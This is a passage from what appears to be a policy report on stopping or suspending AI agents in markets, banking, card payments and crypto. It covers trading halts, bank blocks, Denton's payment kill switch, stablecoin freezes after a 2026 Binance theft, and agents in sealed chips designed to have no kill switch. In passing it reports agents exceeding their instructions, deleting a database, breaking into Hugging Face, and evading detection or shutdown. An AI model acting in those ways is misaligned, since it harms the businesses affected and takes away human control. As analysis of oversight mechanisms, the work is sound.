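The evidence from actual trading is more mixed. A 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where each share had a daily price limit, found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit. It found only weak evidence of the same effect when prices were falling, which matters more here. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms later studied the four halts of March 2020, found no significant magnet effect and recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members had helped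 to run the system they were judging. Three of the four halts also came within about five minutes of the opening, which left very little time for a rush to develop or be measured.

China's two days are also weak evidence, because investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Most likely, the effect exists but is modest when thresholds are far apart, and can be serious when they are close.

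AI agents might strengthen the incentive to sell before a halt. In the ECB experiment, the language models worked out almost exactly how many departures would make leaving the better choice. Such an agent could also work out that it should sell after a 6% fall if trading stops at 7%. If many agents made the same calculation, the real threshold would be 6%, and after a while perhaps 5%. An exchange could make this calculation harder by varying the trigger or keeping part of it secret, but investors would then find it harder to tell whether the exchange had applied its rules fairly.

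### Stopping the market or only its agents

A major practical advantage of a market-wide stop is that nobody needs to know which orders come from AI. When the exchange stops matching orders, no agent can trade there, including agents run by unknown operators. The drawback is that other investors can't trade there either, and they may move their selling to a related market that is still open.

Stopping only the agents would spare those investors, but each agent's order would need a label identifying it as such. India's numbered algorithms come closest to this, although the numbers identify a program without showing whether it uses AI. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee has also concluded that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Such records would help, but an exchange would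 need the information before accepting the order.

The label would also need a definition. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning handle 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. ESMA's survey of European firms found only ten uses of AI in algorithmic trading. The two sources count different things in different places, but the gap suggests that the definition matters a lot. Under a broad definition, stopping "AI" would stop most of the market, while a narrow one might miss a system in which a language model forecasts the price and ordinary code places the order. Operators would also have a motive to avoid the label, since it would mark the orders an exchange could block in a crisis. They could avoid it by having a clerk click "approve" on everything the agent proposed.

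Even with perfect labels, removing the agents could make a crash worse, because some of them may be the main buyers. Suppose investors want to sell £150 million of shares and others are ready to buy £100 million near the current price. Removing the agents would narrow the £50 million gap if they were mostly selling, but widen it if they were mostly buying.

| Situation | Sell orders left | Buy orders left |
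|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | £150m | £100m |
| After it, if agents had placed £120m of the sell orders and £20m of the buy orders | £30m | £80m |
| After it, if agents had placed £50m of the sell orders and £80m of the buy orders | £100m | £20m |

In the middle row, the stop ends the crash. In the last row, sellers offer five times as many shares as buyers want, and the price would probably collapse. Whoever ordered the stop would have to know within seconds which situation applied, and it could differ from one share to the next. The stop would also leave many firms with half-finished hedges at the same time, which their staff would have to complete by hand in a market with few buyers.

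Breeden's phrase was "limit or stop", and limiting may be more promising than stopping. An exchange could slow the agents' sell orders while still accepting their buy orders, though this would favour human sellers and still require labels. When an exchange suspends a single firm, it makes sense to let the firm reduce its positions. That exception would not work in a market-wide stop, because in a crash the sales that reduce positions are the ones driving the price down.

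An exchange could also replace continuous trading with an auction for a few minutes. It would collect everyone's orders and match them at a single price, so that being fastest no longer helps and buyers have time to arrive. The London Stock Exchange already does this for individual shares when their prices move sharply. An auction needs no labels and keeps the agents' buy orders in the market. It would not help if the agents were all still trying to sell when it ended, but then the lower price might be the right one.

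None of this would cover much of the market for gilts (British government bonds), which Hall mentioned to MPs as a place where AI could increase links between key sectors. Dealers trade gilts with their clients by telephone and over several electronic platforms, so there is no single order book to halt. A stop would have to go through each platform and dealer, or through the operators of the agents.

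## Banks and card networks that cut off payment agents

Banks already block AI agents that make payments, while a market-wide stop for trading agents is still only an idea. According to news reports in November 2026, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest were blocking AI agents from their customers' accounts. A bank can do this in seconds without an order from a court or regulator. In Britain and the EU, though, it must have a justified reason and lift the block when that reason ends.

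Banks can cut off payment agents under terms that apply to anyone other than the customer who tries to log in. Lloyds Bank's *Online banking agreement* forbids customers to share their login details with anyone, including the other holder of a joint account, though it has no clause on AI agents. Lloyds can limit access if, for example, it suspects unauthorised use, or if it doesn't recognise the device and isn't reasonably sure who is using it. Barclays (2025) forbids personal customers to give their "payment tools", such as cards and passwords, to anyone else, and warns that those who fail to keep them safe may lose all the money taken. Ulster Bank, a NatWest Group brand, has a similar rule in *Can I share my Anytime Internet Banking login details*.

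These terms restrict how an agent can access an account but don't rule out access altogether. Barclays lets customers use authorised payment initiation providers, companies that ask a bank to make payments from a customer's account, as long as customers don't share their login details. Nationwide's *Open Banking security* explains that the building society deals only with companies approved by the FCA or an equivalent EU regulator, and only through a secure interface. An agent could therefore reach an account if the company behind it had that approval or worked through a company that did.

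Lloyds may check a device's location, the user's biometrics and other features of the device. These checks detect unfamiliar devices better than they detect AI. An agent on a rented server abroad would probably fail them, but one in the customer's browser might pass if the customer has already logged in.

### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

US banks have been more explicit about agents. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup announced in mid-October that outside agents could not log in as customers or move customers' money. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier, apparently prompted the announcements. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocked 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. Some agents had reportedly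 tried to go beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Under terms in force since 24 November, it treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer, accepts no duty to monitor agents and can end an agent's access at any time. Citigroup, Citizens and PNC have also made customers responsible for their agents, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

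A bank that has passed the losses to its customers has less reason to look for a faulty agent and suspend it quickly. British banks have nearly the opposite incentive, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Jess Houlgrave, who runs the crypto payments company WalletConnect, told Payment Expert (2026) that a bank in this position will rationally impose "blanket friction for whole categories" of payment, including on customers who pose little risk. She has a commercial interest in easier crypto transfers, but her reasoning fits agents well, since a bank that might have to cover the losses and can't tell careful agents from careless ones will tend to block them all. It is unclear whether the reimbursement rule would cover a payment where the fraudster deceived the agent and the customer knew nothing about it.

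### A card number for one agent

Giving each agent its own payment credential, with limits, is more precise because someone can cancel it without affecting anything else. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has a card number that works only for packaging, up to £500 a month. If the agent orders boxes in the wrong size, the finance director can cancel that number and every other card keeps working. If it had been using her login, she would have to change the password and probably register her devices again. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for these cancellation requests and to have staff record the agent's name and provider.

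Mastercard and Visa both announced systems of this kind in April 2025. Both build on the tokens already used in phone wallets, which are substitutes for real card numbers. The network ties each token to one agent and to the limits the cardholder has agreed. When the agent buys something, the network checks that the token is active, looks up the real card number and asks the issuing bank to approve the payment. Mastercard also registers and verifies agents before they can use its version, Agent Pay. Visa's version, Intelligent Commerce, lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions.

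As with phone wallets, the issuing bank can suspend or delete a token without affecting the card. The company that requested the token, usually the agent's provider, can generally do so too, and the cardholder has to ask one of them to do it. Suspending or deleting the token stops further approvals but doesn't undo a purchase the bank has already approved. Approval reserves the money, and the merchant collects it later, often when the goods ship, so the merchant can normally still collect for the boxes. The finance director would have to cancel the order, ask for a refund or dispute the charge.

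Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is a set of messages that can accompany a payment by card or other means. The customer signs a "mandate" describing what the agent may buy, and the merchant and payment companies can check the signature. A mandate for shopping while the customer is away has an expiry time and can name the permitted merchants. The protocol doesn't move the money, so a customer who wants to stop the agent before the mandate expires may have to cancel the card or other credential behind it. The payment method's rules then determine what happens to a purchase that was already approved.

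Some of these controls are already in use. Callsign (2026), which sells fraud checks to banks, describes an agent that chose a merchant and bought a book in March 2026, using a working Visa credential and no input from the customer during the purchase. Robinhood's ring-fenced accounts for agents set limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The technology investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), cites Muse's authorised American Express connection, which users can limit or revoke.

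### Denton's payment "kill switch"

If most agents came to depend on such credentials, payment companies could restrain agents for faults unrelated to payments. Peter Denton, of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, argued for this in 2025 in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog where Bank staff write in a personal capacity.

Denton begins with efforts to control AI through the advanced chips used to train it. Chips suit this purpose because governments can detect and count them, a few companies dominate their supply, and sellers can refuse to sell them. But controlling training does little to restrain a finished model, which may become much more capable when someone gives it tools, including money. An agent that can pay could hire people for tasks it cannot do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising.

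Denton argues that payments have the same three useful properties as chips. They are concentrated, because most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. They are detectable, because those companies see the transactions, and excludable, because the companies can refuse to process them. Governments already rely on all three properties to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Denton concludes that if agents depend on companies such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing the agents' access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

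The control would only need to make unwanted behaviour difficult, not impossible. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend, flagging unusual transactions and preparing powers to deny service in high-risk situations. A central bank might hold the emergency powers, and a consumer regulator might run the register. Governments could also relax the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated, whereas deleting a model is harder to reverse.

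The argument also depends on the premise that AI systems without access to finance "cannot act at a meaningful scale". Events in 2026 count against this. The Blaze lists an agent that deleted a company's database and OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that went wrong. An agent can do either kind of damage without buying anything, and an operator who pays for its computers can keep it running after every bank has refused it. Cutting off payments works best when the harm is financial, as with the furniture maker's fraudulent invoices.

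Concentration is the easiest of the three properties to accept. Britain's nine largest banks hold most current accounts, and two networks handle most card payments. Agents could use crypto wallets instead, though Denton notes that they would still need regulated firms to exchange crypto for ordinary money. But companies in a concentrated industry still make separate decisions. As with brokers, an agent suspended by one bank could move to another unless the banks share a list of suspended agents or a regulator tells them all to act.

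### Agents that log in as their owners

Denton's claim that agents' payments are detectable is weaker when an agent uses its owner's ordinary login. According to National Law Review, the bank's systems cannot tell such an agent from the customer, because it has the same permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Faulkner, whose company works with banks, agrees in Digital Transactions (2026) that banks "cannot reliably distinguish" the two. However, Gulf News repeats a banking industry source's statement to Reuters that banks typically spot and block these agents.

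Both accounts could be true, but of different agents. Banks may catch most agents that run on unfamiliar machines or click through pages faster than a person could, and miss those that work slowly on the customer's own laptop. Schwab's 10 to 20 blocks a week don't show what share of agents it catches, because nobody knows how many got through.

Even a good agent detector would block many human customers. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, 10,000 of them by agents, and its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the human customers. It would block 9,000 agents and 99,900 people, or about eleven people for every agent. The bank could ask for a fingerprint instead of blocking the login, but an agent's owner could provide it and let the agent continue.

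A bank can also see a payment without being able to tell that something is wrong with it. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. The purchase would look to a bank like an ordinary, if expensive, grocery order. A credential that required the journalist's approval for each purchase would have stopped it.

If a bank cannot detect whether an agent or its owner is using an account, it cannot exclude the agent without also blocking the owner. Denton's argument therefore applies better to the system that card networks are building than to the logins many agents use now.

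Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself as acting for a customer. Developers of legitimate agents could adopt it, but they have little reason to while banks turn away every agent that identifies itself. Banks that refuse all outside agents may encourage the disguised logins that are hardest to stop.

### Security and competition

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of an agent that moves a customer's idle cash into an account that pays more interest. According to National Law Review, the economist Torsten Slok has warned that agents could move household money from US checking accounts, which pay about 0.1%, into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking would earn at least $330 a year instead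 of $10, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds for its loans. This could cost US banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate.

Several of the firms that block outside agents are building their own tools. JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, which sweeps customers' money between accounts, and Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. In Britain, NatWest has tested an agentic assistant with 25,000 customers, though the trial covered spending insights, not payments. Reuters reported that Lloyds and Starling were also preparing customer trials.

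Banks still have a security reason to treat outside agents differently. A bank can limit its own agent, read its records and switch it off. When an outside agent uses a customer's password, the bank can't limit it or read its records, and can stop it only by locking out the customer too. An outside developer could instead ask for a controlled connection, with a separate credential and a spending cap. If a bank refuses that request but lets its own agent move money under the same limits, security will no longer explain much of the difference in treatment.

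The US banks let approved services read balances, but JPMorgan has given no date for direct access by agents, and the connections Schwab is developing would not let agents move money. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. A federal rule from October 2024 would have required banks to share account data with authorised third parties, but a court blocked its enforcement, and a revised version went to the White House for review in August 2026. National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

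### What the law requires of a bank that blocks

Article 68 of PSD2, the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, already limits this power by setting conditions for blocking a payment instrument or a third party's access to an account. A payment instrument can be a card or an agreed procedure for giving payment instructions, such as an online banking login. Britain has nearly the same rule in regulation 71 of its Payment Services Regulations 2017.

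| | Blocking a customer's card or login | Refusing an authorised third party |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Security, suspected unauthorised or fraudulent use, or a much higher risk that the customer can't repay credit | Evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by that third party |
| Needs a term in the customer's contract | Yes | No |
| Telling the customer | Beforehand if possible, otherwise immediately afterwards | The same |
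| Telling the regulator | Not required by this rule | Immediately, and the regulator assesses the case |
| Ending the block | Unblock or replace the instrument when the reasons end | Restore access when the reasons end |

In both columns, the bank can withhold its explanation if giving it would compromise security or break another law. Barclays' terms closely follow the first column and list the same three reasons. Lloyds promises to restore access "as soon as we’re happy the issue no longer applies", so the bank decides when that is.

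The rule treats the furniture maker's agent differently depending on how it connects. If the agent uses the finance director's login, the bank can block that login for security because someone else has her password. Once she changes the password, that reason no longer applies and the bank must restore her access, but it has no obligation to the agent.

If the agent has its own card token, the bank needs a reason to suspend the token. Forty purchases in a minute would justify suspecting unauthorised use. If the company then confirmed that it had wanted all forty, the bank would have to reactivate the token or issue another.

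Protection is strongest when the agent pays through an authorised payment initiation company. PSD2 gives customers with online accounts a right to use such companies, and a bank that refuses one needs evidence about that company's access. General distrust of AI or fear of losing deposits would not be enough. Wells Fargo's right to end an agent's access at any time would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

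A developer without authorisation gets no such protection, and Meta could not rely on the second column just because a customer had given Muse a password. The rule also sets no deadline for investigating a suspicion. A customer who thinks a British bank is taking too long can complain to the bank and then, if eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. That process is slow for a company that has to pay suppliers this week.

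Article 68 is also poorly suited to an agent that only performs badly. If an agent keeps ordering too much timber from an honest merchant, within the authority its owner gave it, there may be no fraud, security problem or credit risk, and the bank would then have weak grounds for blocking the credential. Article 68 never requires a bank to intervene, but it lets the customer and the bank agree spending limits in advance, and the owner can always ask for a block.

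### The rules that may replace it

The EU has agreed on a successor to PSD2, made up of a third directive and a Payment Services Regulation, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) says the EU is moving the rules on how firms treat customers into the regulation to make them more consistent between countries. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal kept limits on blocking payment instruments. Article 68 of PSD2 continues to apply until the new rules take effect.

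Britain is at an earlier stage. The Treasury consulted from 14 July to 6 October 2026 on rewriting its payment rules, acknowledging that the current ones "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. It asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to payments by agents, and proposed keeping the main consumer protections in legislation while moving more technical requirements into the FCA's rulebook. The limits on blocking could end up in either the legislation or the rulebook. If they were in the rulebook, the FCA could adapt them to agents more quickly than Parliament could, but it could also loosen them more easily.

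The government has decided to revoke the detailed legal requirements for strong customer authentication, which often make customers confirm a payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The FCA will write more flexible rules to replace them. The current requirements are awkward for an agent that pays while its owner is asleep. An earlier change lets a bank delay a suspected fraudulent payment for up to 72 hours, so it can hold a single transfer without suspending the agent or the account.

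A new right of access for variable recurring payments may be the most useful proposal for suspending agents. These payments let a customer permit a third party to take varying amounts from a bank account, within agreed limits, and later withdraw that one permission. An agent's provider could use them much like a card token. HM Treasury has committed to lay legislation for a long-term open banking framework before Parliament by the end of 2026.

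The rest will take longer. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) reports that the Treasury hoped to respond to the consultation in the last quarter of 2026 and to have the new regime in force by the end of 2028, though the 2028 date might slip, according to the article.

In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it issued guidance warning developers that some agents may need authorisation at launch and that others may come to need it as they change, as summarised in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start to move money, arrange loans or make investments. Authorisation would put a developer whose agent makes payments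 under FCA supervision, but it would also give the developer the right not to be shut out by a bank without evidence.

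## Freezing stablecoins, and smart contracts that nobody can stop

An AI agent can pay people without a bank account or card by using a crypto wallet and stablecoins, which are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar each. The issuer can often freeze the tokens at an address remotely, regardless of who controls the address or what software they use, but the freeze covers only that issuer's tokens. Some programs on the same networks have no owner who could stop them, and some developers want to build agents the same way.

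### How an agent pays, and how an issuer stops it

A crypto wallet has an address, which works like an account number, and a private key, a secret code that signs payments. Many computers keep a shared ledger of these payments, called a blockchain. They check each payment's signature but not who or what produced it, so an operator can let an agent pay by giving its software access to the key. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, distinguishes agents that only give advice, those that make payments within set permissions, and those that manage their own funds and sign without human approval. Most existing work is close to the advice-only end of this range.

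A stablecoin runs on a token contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. To pay a supplier $2,000, the agent signs a request to transfer 2,000 tokens to the supplier's address, and the contract updates both balances. The issuer can build a list of blocked addresses into the contract, which then rejects any transfer from a listed address. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, has noted that some issuers can already do this, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Proposes Anti Money Laundering and Sanctions Compliance Rules*.

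Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays overseas suppliers from a wallet that holds $30,000 in USDC (issued by Circle), $15,000 in USDT (issued by Tether) and $5,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A fraudster takes control of the agent, and Circle blocks the wallet's address.

| What the agent has | After Circle's freeze |
|---|---|
| $30,000 in USDC | Stuck until Circle takes the address off its list |
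| $15,000 in USDT | Free to move, unless Tether blocks the address too |
| $5,000 in ether | Free to move, because ether has no issuer |
| USDC it has already sent | Stays with the recipients, unless Circle blocks them as well |
| The ability to create a new address | Unaffected, and the new address can receive USDC |
| Its program and its AI model | Still running |

The agent can therefore still lose $20,000. If it had swapped its USDC for ether a minute before the freeze, it could lose all $50,000. The company could protect itself better with a wallet that runs as a program on the blockchain, with a daily spending limit and a second key that lets the finance director lock it. That lock would cover every asset in the wallet, and she could use it without having to persuade Circle to act.

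A freeze is reversible, so it counts as a suspension, but it suspends only the tokens. Some issuers can also burn tokens, or permanently destroy them, and then issue replacements to the rightful owner.

### Half an hour in October 2026

The largest freeze so far followed the theft of about $6.34 billion from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The attackers misused Binance's internal AI tool to take over two engineers' access. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself. The freeze is still a useful test, because a token contract blocks an address in the same way whether a person or an agent holds the key.

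The times below come from The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 4:05 p.m. | Money begins to leave Binance's wallets |
| About 4:25 p.m. | The attackers have moved most of it |
| 4:38 p.m. | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
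| Less than 30 minutes later | Tether and Circle begin freezing tokens |
| 5:18 p.m. | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| 5:25 p.m. | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |

Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). That fits the timeline only if the 30 minutes are counted from Monahan's message. Tether acted at least 33 minutes after the first money was stolen, and for most of that time nobody had told it. An analyst at the tracing company Chainalysis told a panel that the activity behind his team's automatic alert could have been Binance moving money between its own wallets, so a person had to decide to treat it as theft.

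Other issuers also froze funds, eventually bringing the frozen total to about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. The attackers still held ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. The tracing company TRM Labs estimated these holdings at more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.

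The result probably overstates how well freezing would stop an agent. Someone who holds more than $2 billion in stablecoins can't sell them all in half an hour without running out of buyers. An agent with $30,000 could swap everything in one transaction, so a freeze with the same delay, which still saved billions here, might save the furniture maker nothing.

Freezing the tokens did not return them to Binance either. Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion in tokens over the years, including those from Binance, and has returned about $1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by issuing replacement tokens. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets blocked in October did not belong to the hackers, and warns that an issuer could freeze an address because stolen tokens had passed through it. An agent that accepts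 payments from strangers could have its address frozen this way after any sale.

### Freezing first or waiting for an order

Six months earlier, critics had faulted Circle for not freezing stolen funds. In April 2026 attackers took up to $280 million from Drift Protocol, a crypto trading platform, and moved about $230 million in USDC between blockchains over several hours. Circle had the technical means to stop them. According to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026), chief executive Jeremy Allaire replied that Circle freezes wallets when law enforcement or the courts direct it to, and that a crypto company that has suffered an attack shouldn't make that decision. Others pointed out that Circle could face legal claims if it froze money without an order.

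Tether acts sooner. In the same month it froze $344 million at two addresses, using information from US law enforcement and from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions. OFAC publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank only the next day. Because the freeze came first, the owner could not empty the wallets when OFAC made its announcement. But for a day the owner also had no published decision to challenge, which would have mattered a good deal if the information had been wrong.

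Allaire's position causes less delay when the police act quickly. In October he announced that Circle had frozen funds "in coordination with law enforcement", and it had started at about the same time as Tether. Semana's *Posible hackeo a Binance sacude al mundo de las criptomonedas* (2026) reproduces his post. But the largest crypto theft in history gets immediate attention from the FBI, and a furniture maker who reports a misbehaving agent will wait longer.

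### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technical ability to obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or burn its tokens or prevent their transfer, and does obey such orders. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* explains that this duty extends to tokens in wallets whose owners hold their own keys and have never dealt with the issuer. An AI agent's wallet would usually be of this kind.

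The main safeguards in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* are in its definition of a lawful order. A court or an authorised federal agency must issue the order under federal law. The order must be final and valid, identify with "reasonable particularity" the tokens or accounts to block, and be subject to "judicial or administrative review" or appeal.

An order that listed the address of the furniture maker's agent would meet the second condition. An order to freeze every wallet used by agents built on a certain model probably would not, because an issuer sees addresses and cannot tell which belong to such agents. The authority would first have to trace and list the addresses, and the agents could open new ones in the meantime.

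The right to review gives limited protection, because the definition sets no maximum length for a freeze and leaves the procedure to whatever other law authorizes the order. A business whose agent is frozen by mistake could win its case only after its suppliers had stopped delivering. The definition also covers only what an issuer must do when it receives an order, so Circle and Tether could continue to disagree about whether an issuer should act earlier on its own initiative.

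The act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest, but its rule on money laundering and sanctions will apply later. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a final rule on matters such as reserves, redemption and capital. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. FinCEN and OFAC (2026) proposed that rule in April, and Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 5 November. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after the agencies issue a final version, so late 2027 is about the earliest possible date.

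The proposal would require issuers to have the technology and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law, and to carry out lawful orders such as seizure warrants. But the duties to check customers and report suspicious activity would cover only an issuer's direct dealings with its own customers, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Issuers would therefore have to be able to stop an agent that trades tokens with third parties, but would not have to monitor it for misbehavior. Somebody else would have to notice the problem, as Monahan did in October. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the agencies also chose not to define "burn", which is odd because burning is the only measure on the list that destroys the tokens.

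### Tornado Cash and contracts without an owner

Issuers can control their token contracts because they wrote that power into them. A smart contract, which is any program that runs on a blockchain, can also be written without it. If the developers give up every means of changing the program, it becomes immutable and will keep carrying out valid requests for as long as the blockchain runs.

Tornado Cash is the best-known example. It is a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. OFAC sanctioned it for helping criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder money. Six users sued the Treasury, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

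The case depended on the meaning of "property". The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The developers had irrevocably given up control of the immutable contracts, and the court held that these were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, 2024). OFAC had therefore exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

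The judgment concerns the reach of one statute and creates no general right to run unstoppable software. Congress could extend the statute to cover smart contracts that nobody can stop. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that many projects that call themselves decentralised keep some control over their services, so the court's reasoning seems not to apply to them.

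Even with a new statute, a government could punish people for using an immutable contract, but there would be nobody it could order to stop the contract. Stablecoin issuers can partly get around this. If Circle blocked the contract's address, the USDC in it would be frozen, including the deposits of honest users, but any ether could still be withdrawn.

### The EU's duty to include a stop

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires some smart contracts to have a mechanism for safely terminating or interrupting them. It also requires access controls and an archive of each contract's code and transactions, so that people can later find out what happened.

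However, Article 36 applies to few payments because it covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains. For example, it requires a way to stop a contract that the maker of an industrial saw uses to release the saw's sensor readings to a repair company, but not a mixer or a contract that lends or swaps tokens for an AI agent.

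The European Commission proposed deleting even this narrow duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion because it considers the provision unworkable. A stop function defeats the purpose of an immutable contract because users have to trust whoever controls it. That objection is stronger for contracts the article doesn't cover, since an agreement to share data hardly needs to be unstoppable. The Data Act changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, and Article 36 remains law until they pass.

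### Agents that nobody is meant to control

Some developers want an agent to be as independent as the Tornado Cash contracts. A language model is too large to run on a blockchain, so they put the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. The machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The agent keeps its private key there, and the chip can produce a proof that the original program is still running. The agent can rent machines from a network of independent hosts, and in principle it can keep running for as long as it can pay them in cryptocurrency.

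*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) examines why anyone would want this, drawing on interviews with 13 people who have experience of such agents and on ten recorded talks. The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell everything and leave. A stop function that a person controls would bring back the risk these investors are trying to avoid. In the paper's comparison with ordinary agents, the entry for a kill switch is "No by Default".

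That makes errors harder to correct. On Spore.fun, an experimental platform where agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, people flooded one agent's social media feed with messages about a token until it mistakenly treated some as its own. The operator of an ordinary agent would suspend it and clean up its memory. Another participant said proving that one of these agents has shut down for good is technically very difficult. If so, Zhu and Wang's "cannot tell" result would be the normal outcome.

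In practice, the agents in the study were less independent than the theory suggests. One participant observed that the models and much of the logic run elsewhere, and that the agents interact with the public on ordinary centralised platforms. Another said that an agent with all its logic in smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. The model developer can also refuse an agent's requests, unless the agent runs a model with downloadable weights.

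Some builders also include a way to change or stop their agents. The developer of one agent that runs entirely inside a sealed chip described a system in which a single key, a group of key holders or a vote can control its updates. Spore.fun automatically ends an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This trigger measures investors' support for the agent, so it would not stop one that was defrauding people profitably.

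Control over an agent also has legal consequences for its builders. One builder said that his team had not launched the token associated with its agent but was still legally responsible because it could keep the agent running or stop it. If that is right, a developer who fears liability has a reason to give up the ability to stop the agent, which a regulator would want the developer to keep. Holding people responsible for launching an agent they cannot stop would remove much of that incentive.

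Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that they found many participants through referrals and that most were developers and industry pioneers, who know how the agents work but may overstate the agents' independence. More recent papers differ in emphasis. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call agents that cover their own costs without human involvement a near-term possibility, while conceding that people still launch most agents and set their goals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that a wallet does not free an agent from human control, because somebody can still shut down the servers or the model it depends on. That is true of a rented server with a known owner, but it is less reassuring when the agent can move its program to another host before the first one shuts it down.

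### Exchanges and issuers as the remaining gates

Denton expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become points of control even in decentralised networks. The Binance theft partly supports this, since issuers stopped 45% of the money. A lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* thought the bitcoin and ether could be recovered only if the thieves sent them to an exchange or broker able and willing to freeze them, or if the police obtained the private keys.

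The one exception was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose Security Council used its emergency powers to freeze 8,426 ether that the thieves held there. So even a coin without an issuer can be frozen if it is held on a network whose controller has that power. But the council froze only a small share of the stolen funds, and an agent could avoid such powers by keeping its ether on Ethereum itself.

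Exchanges are slower than issuers to stop funds because someone, often police in another country, has to tell them which addresses to look for. A Thai police officer on The National's panel complained that by the time his colleagues finish the paperwork, "the money is gone". Investigators can still trace funds on a public ledger long afterwards, although a mixer can break the trail.

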